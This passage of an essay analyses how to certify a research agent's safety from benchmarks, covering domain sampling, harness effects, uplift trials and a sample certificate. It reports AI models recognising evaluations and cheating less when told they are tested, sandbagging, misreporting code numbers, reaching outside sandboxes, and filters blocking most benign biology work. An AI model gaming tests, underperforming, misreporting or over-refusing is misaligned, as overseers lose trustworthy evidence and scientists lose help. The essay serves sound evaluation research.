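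Pharmacology was the worst domain for 24 of the 26 models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a wider safety benchmark that covers seven scientific domains, found the same pattern. When asked directly, without jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 63.4% of pharmacy requests and to between 11.7% and 24.5% of requests in the other six domains. A prediction interval calculated from those six rates would have had an upper limit of 33%, far below the pharmacy rate.

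This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Tong and colleagues took their pharmacology requests from SOSBench and, judging by the published percentages, seem to have used only about 41 of them. Llama 3.3 70B's rates were about 20 points lower in their study than in SOSBench for medicine, pharmacology and psychology, the three domains where both groups used only SOSBench requests. Pharmacology was the worst of the three in both studies. The order of domains therefore seems more stable across evaluators than the rates are, and a pass mark depends on those rates.

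The ranking of domains can also change. When Tong and colleagues applied jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate in pharmacy fell to 0.5%, its lowest rate in the seven domains. The jailbreak wording may have made the model more cautious. A developer that tested only with jailbreaks would have concluded that pharmacy was the safest domain.

### Task sampling in human tests

Educational researchers met the same problem when schools began to assess science with practical work instead of multiple-choice questions. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) had 186 pupils aged about 10 to 12 each carry out three investigations: measuring how much water paper towels absorb, working out the electrical contents of a closed box, and finding out which environments sow bugs prefer. A pupil who did well on one task often did badly on another, and this inconsistency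 was the main source of measurement error. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that measuring science achievement reliably would require many tasks.

Medical educators call the equivalent finding case specificity. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka found that doctors who diagnosed one simulated patient well might do poorly with the next. Later studies commonly found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on different cases. An exam needs 10 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8 if the correlation is 0.3, and 36 if it is 0.1. Many examiners therefore replaced a few long cases with many short ones. For the same reason, the developer should prefer 40 domains with six items each to six domains with 40 items each.

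*Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up to the study of the three investigations, calls task sampling the "Achilles' heel" of such tests. It recommends dividing tasks into types before sampling, using many tasks, or both. It also reports a correction from Cronbach and three other researchers, who noted that pupils usually do each task only once, so a poor result may reflect a bad day rather than a weakness at that kind of task. Evaluators can tell the two apart more easily with an agent, since they can clear its memory and rerun the same item.

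The human results are a reason for caution about untested domains, but they can't be used to estimate how well an agent's safety carries over to them. Practical science and diagnosis are skills that depend on what a person knows about the particular subject, such as sow bugs or kidneys. Declining hazardous work might carry over to new fields more easily, and the correlation of 0.62 among the safer models suggests that it does to some extent. But an agent has to recognise a hazard before it can decline the work, and recognising hazards in toxicology takes knowledge of toxicology.

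### Why the tested domains are not a random sample

Every bound so far assumes that the tested domains are a random sample of the domains that matter. Benchmark designers rarely choose domains that way. Jiang and colleagues chose their six domains because existing regulations explicitly govern them. This excluded fields whose dangers no regulator has yet listed, and a developer may also have given those fields less attention in safety training.

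Suppose a developer had tested GPT-5 only in biology, chemistry, physics and psychology. The prediction interval for a new domain would run from 6% to 18%, and the true rates in medicine and pharmacology are both far above 18%. The calculation is correct, but the four tested domains happen to be alike, and nothing in their results would have shown the developer that other domains were different.

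Some published claims rest on even narrower evidence. SciSafetyBench has the same layout as the developer's test, with 40 research tasks in each of six domains. But *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared its agent with two other research agents on only 20 tasks, all from biology. The paper's headline safety improvement of 35% matches a rise from 2.45 to 3.30 on a five-point scale in a table that covers only those 20 tasks, so the improvement has been shown only for biology.

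Domain names can also mislead. Pharmacology seems to be the closest of the developer's six domains to toxicology, because both study what a substance does at a given dose. If so, the agent's 40 passes in pharmacology are better evidence for a toxicology laboratory than its 40 in nuclear physics. But SOSBench's pharmacology requests concern drugs of abuse, including how to make them, and an agent could pass such a test and still help someone choose a poison. The relevance of pharmacology results depends on what the items ask for, and only ten of the developer's 40 pharmacology items conceal the harm. Passing ten items leaves an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

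### Goodman's problem

Random sampling would deal with much of this, but extending any result to new cases raises a deeper difficulty, which Reynolds takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented a rival property, "grue", which applies to emeralds examined before a certain date if they are green and to emeralds first examined after that date if they are blue. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue, so the observations fit both hypotheses equally well. But the hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after it.

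Benchmark results have rival descriptions that, unlike grue, are not artificial. The developer's 240 passes could mean that its agent declines hazardous work, that it declines requests naming something on an official list of dangerous materials, or that it declines hazardous requests only in fields its safety training covered. All three explanations predict the same responses to the 240 items, but different responses to a toxicologist who asks which common medicine would be hardest to detect after a death.

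Reynolds argues that counting domains does not show which explanation of a model's success is right. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or it may do well only with familiar formats, with material that overlaps its training data, or on short tasks without tools. Tests in ten more domains would not help if they all shared those features. An evaluator has to vary the suspected feature or sample the cases the claim is about.

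Goodman's answer was to prefer descriptions that have worked well in past predictions, as "green" has and "grue" has not. Reynolds asks only that evaluators state the rule by which they extend a result, so that others can criticise and revise it. This is probably more useful for research agents, since "declines hazardous work" has no long record of successful prediction.

The argument against counting domains is strongest when someone picked the domains for convenience. If the developer froze its agent and an outsider then drew domains at random, the number tested would matter. If the agent was safe only in fields its training covered, the outsider would probably soon draw a field where it was unsafe. After 59 domains without a safety failure, it would be implausible that the agent was unsafe in more than 5% of all domains. Random sampling still would not expose a weakness that the test doesn't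 probe in any domain, such as one that appears only in projects spread over many sessions.

Reynolds accepts that correlated results across domains are better evidence than the number of domains tested, but warns that the correlations may not last. Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models and found a strong general factor behind 12 tests. In a preliminary study of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one dimension explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. The correlations among SOSBench's domains could similarly weaken when developers change how they train models.

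### Separate studies that do not form a chain

Reynolds's main contribution is to explain why studies that are each sound may not combine into a strong safety case, even when they seem to. For example, a developer without toxicology results might rely on one study showing that its agent behaves safely in six other domains and another showing that reviewers in toxicology laboratories catch nearly all dangerous plans.

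Reynolds checks whether one study's conclusion can be the starting point of the next by comparing the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differs, the difference needs its own evidence. The object changes, for example, if the developer trains its agent further on toxicology papers before selling it. Jiang and colleagues tested BioMistral, a model with extra training on biomedical text, and it broke policy on 90.2% of their biology requests. They suggest that such training can weaken earlier safety training.

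One of Reynolds's invented examples involves two studies. In the first, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In the second, lawyers who review drafts from a legal search tool catch 99% of fabricated citations. These results do not show that reviewed memos are sound. If the tool overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos are defective, and neither study would have measured this because the first did not test search and the second counted only fabrications.

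Sellers of legal research tools made a similar mistake. They advertised the tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Researchers later found that two of the leading products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Combining two studies can give a wrong answer even if they match on all five points. Suppose better systems produce fewer defective drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of defects on average across all systems. If the best systems make subtle errors and the worst make obvious ones, reviewers will catch fewer than 90% of the best systems' errors. For the developer, this would mean that reviewers are most likely to miss the rare toxicology requests that get past its agent.

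Studies can each support a claim separately, without forming a chain, but they then need to be independent. The pharmacy results from ForesightSafety Bench add only a little to those from SOSBench because the two are not fully independent. A direct study of the target domain can also replace the chain. If the developer tests its agent on toxicology requests, it no longer needs to argue from six other domains.

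Reynolds's method has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. Nobody can be sure they have listed every difference that matters, and a developer can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. The method also sets no standard for how much evidence is enough, so it has to be used alongside the bounds.

### Drawing domains from a list

Drawing the test domains at random is the most direct way to justify the assumption of random sampling. The developer could freeze its agent and have someone else draw the domains from an existing classification of scientific fields. The bounds then apply to the fields in that classification.

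A finite list makes the task somewhat easier. If the list has 50 fields and six test clean, as many as 18 of the 50 (36%) could still be unsafe. To conclude that no more than five are unsafe, the developer needs 19 clean fields, compared with 29 if the list were endless.

The result depends on how the list divides up science. If the list splits pharmacology into five subfields, pharmacology has five chances of being selected, and if the agent is weak in all five, the share of unsafe fields rises even though the agent behaves the same. Any list will also miss new fields. And a laboratory that knows at most 10% of fields are unsafe still does not know whether toxicology is one of them, which is a serious gap if there is some reason to suspect that it is.

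### Testing the most dissimilar domains

The developer could instead choose the domains in which its agent seems most likely to fail. Suppose an agent with a general disposition to decline would have a 95% chance of passing the test in any domain. An agent with separately trained habits would have a 90% chance in domains close to its training and a 50% chance in remote ones. Passing in three close domains multiplies the odds of a general disposition by only 1.2. Passing in three remote ones multiplies them by nearly seven. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the three results as independent.)

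Swaminathan and colleagues built a checker that looks for dangerous sequences of tool calls that each seem harmless on their own. With the checker and their other safeguards, between 91.3% and 95.9% of an agent's tool calls were safe in five of SciSafetyBench's six domains. In the sixth, information science, 86.6% were safe, just below the interval of 89% to 99% predicted from the other five.

The checker was designed around physical science, where an agent might look up a compound, plan its synthesis and improve the conditions. In one information science task, the agent combined a staff directory, a publication database and salary bands into profiles of individual employees, and the checker did not recognise the pattern. Overall, it detected 9 of 14 dangerous sequences in information science and 54 of 66 in other domains. With so few cases, the gap could be chance, but the checker's design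 gives a good reason to think it is real.

Deliberately chosen domains cannot show how common failures are, for the same reason a red team's successes cannot. Choosing them also requires a theory of which differences between domains matter. For a behaviour test, the most important difference may be how closely hazardous requests resemble everyday work. By that measure, pharmacology and toxicology are both far from virology, even though all three are life sciences.

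### Carrying a result to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when an experimental result from one population holds in another where nobody can run the experiment. They complain that researchers usually list threats to generalizing a result but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats makes them look prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism.

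*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether two populations have enough in common for a result from one to carry over to the other despite their differences. The researcher draws a diagram of causes and effects and marks each place where the populations may differ. Formal rules then show whether the result can carry over, which for some diagrams it cannot, and what data would be needed.

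In the simplest favourable case, the populations differ only in their mix of cases. The earlier calculation, which reweighted an agent's failure rate from 2% to 6.4% to allow for more concealed requests in a toxicology laboratory, relied on this assumption. It is valid if the agent fails on 8% of concealed toxicology requests, the same rate as for concealed requests elsewhere. In the diagram, toxicology would then affect the kind of request but would not separately affect how the agent responds to each kind.

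If toxicology also changes the response, perhaps because the agent knows less about poisons than about viruses, reweighting does not work and the developer needs data from toxicology. The formal method cannot show which diagram is correct, but it identifies a specific assumption that the developer can test by writing some concealed toxicology requests and comparing the failure rate on them with 8%.

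If the developer is already writing toxicology items, it might as well write enough to support the claim directly. That takes 149 independent items without a failure, fewer than the 240 it has already run. Showing that at most 10% of domains are unsafe would take 4,321 items, and toxicology could still be one of the unsafe domains. Extrapolating from other domains is worth the effort mainly when a developer cannot know in advance where customers will use its agent.

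## Checking scores against the deployed agent and real laboratory work

Suppose the developer writes 149 independent toxicology items and its agent passes all of them. This result supports the claim about toxicology if customers receive the same agent that took the test and it handles their requests the same way it handled the test items. The number of items doesn't affect either condition, so the developer needs evidence from outside the test.

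### One model in five harnesses

The results for SafeScientist and for deep research agents showed that a harness, the software around a model, can make the model safer or more dangerous. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured this effect by changing only the harness. They tested each of four GPT models alone and in five harnesses built for chemistry and biology research, using the same 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful.

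Each request ran three times. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, when the user simply asked and made no attempt at a jailbreak:

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
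| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

With GPT-5.2, three harnesses raised the rate from 2% to between 20% and 72%, and the other two hardly changed it. If the harness made no difference, even the smallest of the three increases, from one request to ten, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference between 2% and 4% is a single request, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

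The size of the increase depends on how harmful responses are counted. For GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, 72% of requests produced a harmful reply on at least one of three tries, while 50% of individual replies were harmful.

GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, showed no increase in any harness, but when Lee and colleagues used an adaptive jailbreak, its rate rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% with one. On direct requests in DrugAgent, only 1.3% of its replies were harmful, yet it explicitly refused just 8.7% of the time. The published figures don't show what the other replies contained. If many were failed attempts to help, the model passed those tests because it lacked the skill to help, and a model with better chemistry skills would fail them.

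A developer also cannot infer a harness's effect on safety from its effect on ability. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 76% without making it more compliant, while DrugAgent cut accuracy to 28% and made the model far more compliant. Lee and colleagues also switched off tools or memory in two of the harnesses, which changed the jailbreak's success rate by at most six percentage points. They do not know which parts of a harness cause the change in compliance.

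All the requests concern chemistry, and there are only 50. An agent that fails on one of 50 independent requests could have a true failure rate as high as 9%. The judges were three instances of GPT-5.5, from the same company as every model tested, and no chemist checked whether the harmful replies would work. For these reasons, I would not put much weight on the exact rates.

 The same judges scored the models with and without a harness, though, so their general strictness cannot explain a rise from 2% to 72%.

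Lee and colleagues recommend testing the complete agent, keeping the bare model as a reference, and repeating the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or control logic change. A few test items would reveal a change as large as DrugAgent's. But if an update raised the failure rate to only 5%, the developer would again need 59 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Instructions alone can greatly change an agent's behavior. Anthropic's Siren test gives an agent routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and leaves something useful just outside it. Recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A toxicology laboratory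 that rewrites the developer's system prompt to suit its own procedures may therefore be using an agent that nobody has tested.

The length of the work matters too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. The developer's test items would also have missed such failures if each ended after a few steps.

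### Agents that recognise the test

An agent can also behave differently in testing than in deployment because it recognises the test, even if the two versions are technically identical. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

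A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Assessors need to know how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour and in which direction, and the post's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either. Anthropic does accept that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

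A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

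Agents can look less safe in a test than in real use, even when they often recognise the test. OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and in 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

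The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test's purpose. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

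The same confusion could arise in a scientific benchmark. An agent may answer a disguised poisoning request because it mistakes the request for a test of needless refusal, or refuse an ordinary toxicology question because it mistakes the question for a safety test. The developer cannot tell which way the agent's score is biased without evidence of how the agent behaves in real use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that scored better on the test tended to do better in production. The test was therefore useful for ranking models, but a certificate depends on the rates, which were wrong by up to 37 points.

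More AI models are also learning to recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as US models. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about how they were graded or overseen as capability training continued, both in games and in safety tests. This behaviour may therefore increase without developers intending it, and the next agent may recognise a simulated laboratory that last year's agent treated as real.

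### Why more items do not remove the bias

Suppose an agent fails on 4% of hazardous requests that it takes to be genuine, but on only 0.1% of those it suspects are tests. It suspects 96% of the test items and 10% of the requests in real use. Its expected failure rates are:

- in the test: 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 4% = 0.26%
- in use: 0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 4% = 3.6%

In use, the agent fails almost twice as often as the developer's limit of 1 in 50, but it has an 87% chance of meeting the pass mark of 239 out of 240. Running 24,000 items instead would give an estimated failure rate of 0.26%, with a narrow interval of about 0.2% to 0.3%, but this estimate would still be too low by a factor of 14 for the agent in use.

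Adding items reduces random error because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. The error here goes in the same direction on nearly every item, so it would not average out. Repeating the test would give similar results, which an assessor could easily mistake for good reliability. Person-fit statistics would probably not help, since they mostly miss agents that are cautious throughout.

The developer could try to count only the items on which the agent showed no suspicion that it was being tested. At a recognition rate of 96%, that leaves about ten of the 240 items, and the developer would need about 3,700 items to get the required 149. Even then, the items the agent fails to recognise may not be representative of the rest, and an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

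To check whether an agent behaves differently when told it is being tested, a developer can add a line saying so to a random half of the items, as peralice's experiment did. This works only if the agent sometimes fails. If it passes every item, the announcement can't improve its score, and the developer would have to use harder items.

More realistic test material helps more. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them while another model simulates the tools' replies. Inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal that the conversation is a test. This developer would also have trouble finding enough suitable conversations. If one request in a thousand is hazardous, its staff would have to search about 149,000 logged requests to find 149 hazardous ones, and none of its existing customers are toxicology laboratories.

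### Deliberate underperformance

An agent could hide dangerous knowledge by deliberately giving wrong answers on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag (deliberately underperform) when prompted to, but it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the institute's trends report. In December 2025 AISI also published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The finding about spontaneous sandbagging is now a year old, and models have since become much better at recognising tests. A sandbagging agent would first need to recognise a test, so the finding is weak reassurance about a current agent.

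Crude sandbagging can be detected when it pushes a score below chance. An agent that knew nothing would get about 318 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right by guessing, give or take about 30. If an agent got only 255 right, it would be avoiding correct answers, which requires knowing them. An agent could sandbag without scoring below chance by answering at random or by missing only the hardest questions. The developer can also compare the result with the agent's performance on harmless work of similar difficulty, where it has less reason to hold back.

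An agent's own account of its work can be similarly misleading. In some of Fable 5.2's runs, the model reported using different numbers from those in its code. The graders had marked these runs as cheating, and peralice at first thought the graders were wrong. A judge that read only the agent's summary would have passed these runs.

### What counts as a criterion

In testing, a criterion is an outcome outside the test that the score is supposed to predict, such as students' later grades for a university entrance exam. Criterion validity is how well the scores predict that outcome, and the only way to establish it is to measure both the scores and the outcome.

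The natural criterion for a behaviour test is how often the agent gives unsafe help to real users. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is of this kind, but it covers programming rather than science. The criterion for a capability test is what people can do with the agent that they could not do without it. Researchers measure this with an uplift trial, in which some participants have AI and others do not.

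An uplift trial costs far more than a benchmark, and it yields one result for one set of models. Researchers would need trials of many models with different scores to calculate a correlation between benchmark scores and uplift. The trials so far can show whether a high score goes with a large benefit in a particular case, but researchers cannot use them to convert scores into estimates of uplift.

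### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest public trial of this kind to include hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous topics.

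Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a gene therapy virus as a stand-in. The instructions gave only the goal. Participants were taught no methods and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

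The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result doesn't show a benefit, but it is only weak evidence against one. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

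Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the registered analysis.

The results for partial progress are more consistent. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People who get further in eight weeks might finish in six months, and someone with a serious plan to cause harm might have that long.

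In the transcripts, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. The AI group ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. The 57 novices answered questions or wrote programs to complete tasks from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one task each, either with or without AI.

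AI multiplied participants' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Without AI, they were right about 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or about 18% accuracy, close to the paper's figure of just over 17%. The abstract mistakenly describes participants as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but 4.16 is the increase in their odds, and their accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

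On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which weakens the comparison with them. On one virology design task, novices with AI did no better than novices without it, but both groups had received the key scientific paper.

Safeguards seem to have been little obstacle. Of the participants who used AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

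### How both results can hold

Laboratory work takes manual skill that a chatbot cannot supply, but this does not explain why the relative gain was so much smaller. Suppose a novice needs a correct plan to succeed and has a 10% chance of carrying one out. If AI raised the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 60%, completion would rise from 2% to 6%. The lack of manual skill would make success rare with or without AI, but AI would still triple the rate.

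The gain shrinks if people without AI can also find a correct plan. If AI raises the chance of finding one only from 60% to 80%, completion rises from 6% to 8%, a ratio of 1.33. In a group of 77 people, that is one or two extra successes, which a trial like Active Site's could not detect.

The two studies fit this account fairly well. The Virology Capabilities Test uses questions whose answers are hard to find online, which keeps the scores of people without AI close to zero. Active Site's participants had eight weeks, and there are plenty of instructional videos for ordinary methods such as cell culture. The design task also supports this account, because AI gave no advantage when both groups received the key paper. Question format may also have contributed, as it does in other tests.

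On most of the benchmarks that allowed the comparison, models working alone beat novices who were using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices scored 42.2%. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how much the model improves a novice's performance, even on tasks outside the laboratory.

Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Anthropic has since asked teams of experts to work on difficult biological and other scenarios with Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for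 work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of its ideas.

These figures suggest that models now save experts a good deal of time. But they are opinions and estimates, and the task was to produce a written report, so they are not grounds for revising Active Site's result for novices working in the lab.

### Epoch AI's critique and the case for precaution

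Before either trial appeared, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. Public benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached top scores on most of these benchmarks. Like WMDP's designers, Ho and Berg found a low score easier to interpret than a high one, because benchmarks leave out much of the real work.

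The companies' other tests were hard to assess because the companies published so little about them. In one Anthropic trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement, which would be a score of 125%. Scores above 100% may have been possible, but the published description did not include the maximum. Four of the eight companies had released no information about biological tests.

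Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt that AI makes biological weapons much easier to build. The first is that making a virus takes physical skill that comes only with practice. The second is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Tests at the time barely examined either obstacle. Active Site's trial later examined the first, but it could not examine the second because every participant was given a stocked laboratory.

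Despite all this, Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had claimed only that it could no longer clearly rule out the model helping an amateur build a weapon. Such a decision can be sensible without an exact prediction. If the safeguards cost $2 million a year and a disaster would cost $50 billion, the safeguards are worth having as long as they reduce the yearly chance of disaster by more than 1 in 25,000, even though no benchmark or trial can measure a chance that small.

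Precaution has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Help Net Security reports that the filters on Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks and pass them to a less capable model, although organisations can apply for access to a version with fewer restrictions. Scientists doing harmless work therefore face delays and get worse answers. If a company keeps its safeguards until a test rules out the danger, and no test can, the safeguards become permanent. Someone still has to decide how much evidence would be enough to relax them.

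Doubt about what a score means justifies only more caution, whether that means adding safeguards or declining to certify an agent as safe. If a developer dismisses a high capability score because benchmarks are only weakly linked to laboratory results, it cannot then treat a low score as proof that its agent is harmless.

### Agents that do the work themselves

Both uplift trials measured how much AI helps people with biology. A research agent with a laboratory robot needs much less help from people. When GPT-5 ran experiments in Ginkgo's laboratory, robots did the pipetting, so the clumsiness that stopped many of Active Site's novices would not have mattered. The low completion rates in Active Site's trial are therefore little reassurance about an agent with access to automated equipment. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone, which is another reason for caution.

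Neither trial directly tests the developer's claim, which is about how its agent responds to hazardous requests. A record of those responses in toxicology laboratories would do so, but it would accumulate very slowly. At the 20 hazardous requests a year assumed earlier, a year without a failure would put an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. Reaching 149 requests would take seven and a half years, and the developer would have replaced the agent long before then.

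Planting test requests would be faster. With the laboratory's consent, a few trusted staff could add hazardous requests to ordinary projects, using their normal accounts and the laboratory's own harness, with harmless liquids in the robot. The agent would see the same files, tools and long working history as usual, so it would have fewer clues that it was being tested. The developer could collect 149 results in a few months and compare the failure rate with the benchmark failure rate.

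A large gap between the two rates would show that the benchmark cannot substitute for observing real use, at least in toxicology, while a small gap would be the first direct evidence that it can. Planted requests are written by people imagining how a poisoner would behave, and a real poisoner might phrase things differently or be more patient. Planted requests also don't measure how often real poisoners use the agent, which the developer needs to know to estimate the total harm.

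## Writing the certificate and judging one written by others

The developer can now sell its agent to laboratories in the six tested domains and collect evidence from toxicology laboratories later. For those sales it needs a certificate, a written claim detailed enough for an outsider to tell what the developer tested and when the result stops applying.

### What the certificate should contain

STREAM (the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), a 2025 checklist for biological and chemical benchmarks, already provides part of a template for the certificate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) summarises its 28 criteria, which include the exact model version, the number of items, how well the graders agreed, the uncertainty of the score, and the results that would have led to a different conclusion.

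Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes some of the same recommendations. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends checking model judges against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

STREAM's checklist has no entry for an expiry date or for the domains a test left out, and a certificate for a research agent needs both. The developer's could look like this (the judging results are invented):

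| Part | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.0 of the agent in its standard harness, with literature search and control of a liquid-handling robot |
| Users | Registered laboratory staff who do not use jailbreaks |
| Domains | Virology, bacteriology, organic chemistry, pharmacology, materials science and nuclear physics. **This certificate does not cover toxicology.** |
| Tasks | 240 hazardous requests, 40 per domain: 180 open and 60 concealed; 168 on planning experiments, 48 on running them and 24 on interpreting them |
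| Result | 240 safe replies in 240. With 95% confidence, the average failure rate on requests like these is below 3.2%, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within domains. For any single domain the bound is 7.2%, assuming independent items. |
| Scoring | A model judge rated each reply from 1 to 4 for how workable a procedure it gave, and 3 or 4 counted as unsafe. The judge caught all 60 replies in a sample that experts had found unsafe, so it probably misses fewer than 5%. |
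| Attempts | The developer ran this test once, on one version. |
| Known gaps | No concealed requests about interpreting results, no accidents, no projects spread over several sessions, no harmless requests for comparison, and no check on whether the agent recognised the test |
| Expiry | Six months after the test, or as soon as anyone changes the model, instructions, tools, memory or control logic |

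Because results within a domain are correlated, the certificate supports a claim of only about 1 failure in 31, not the 1 in 50 that the developer wanted. The sales department will want to advertise a failure rate of 1.2%, which treats the items as independent, so a careful buyer should ask whether the published figure accounts for the correlation.

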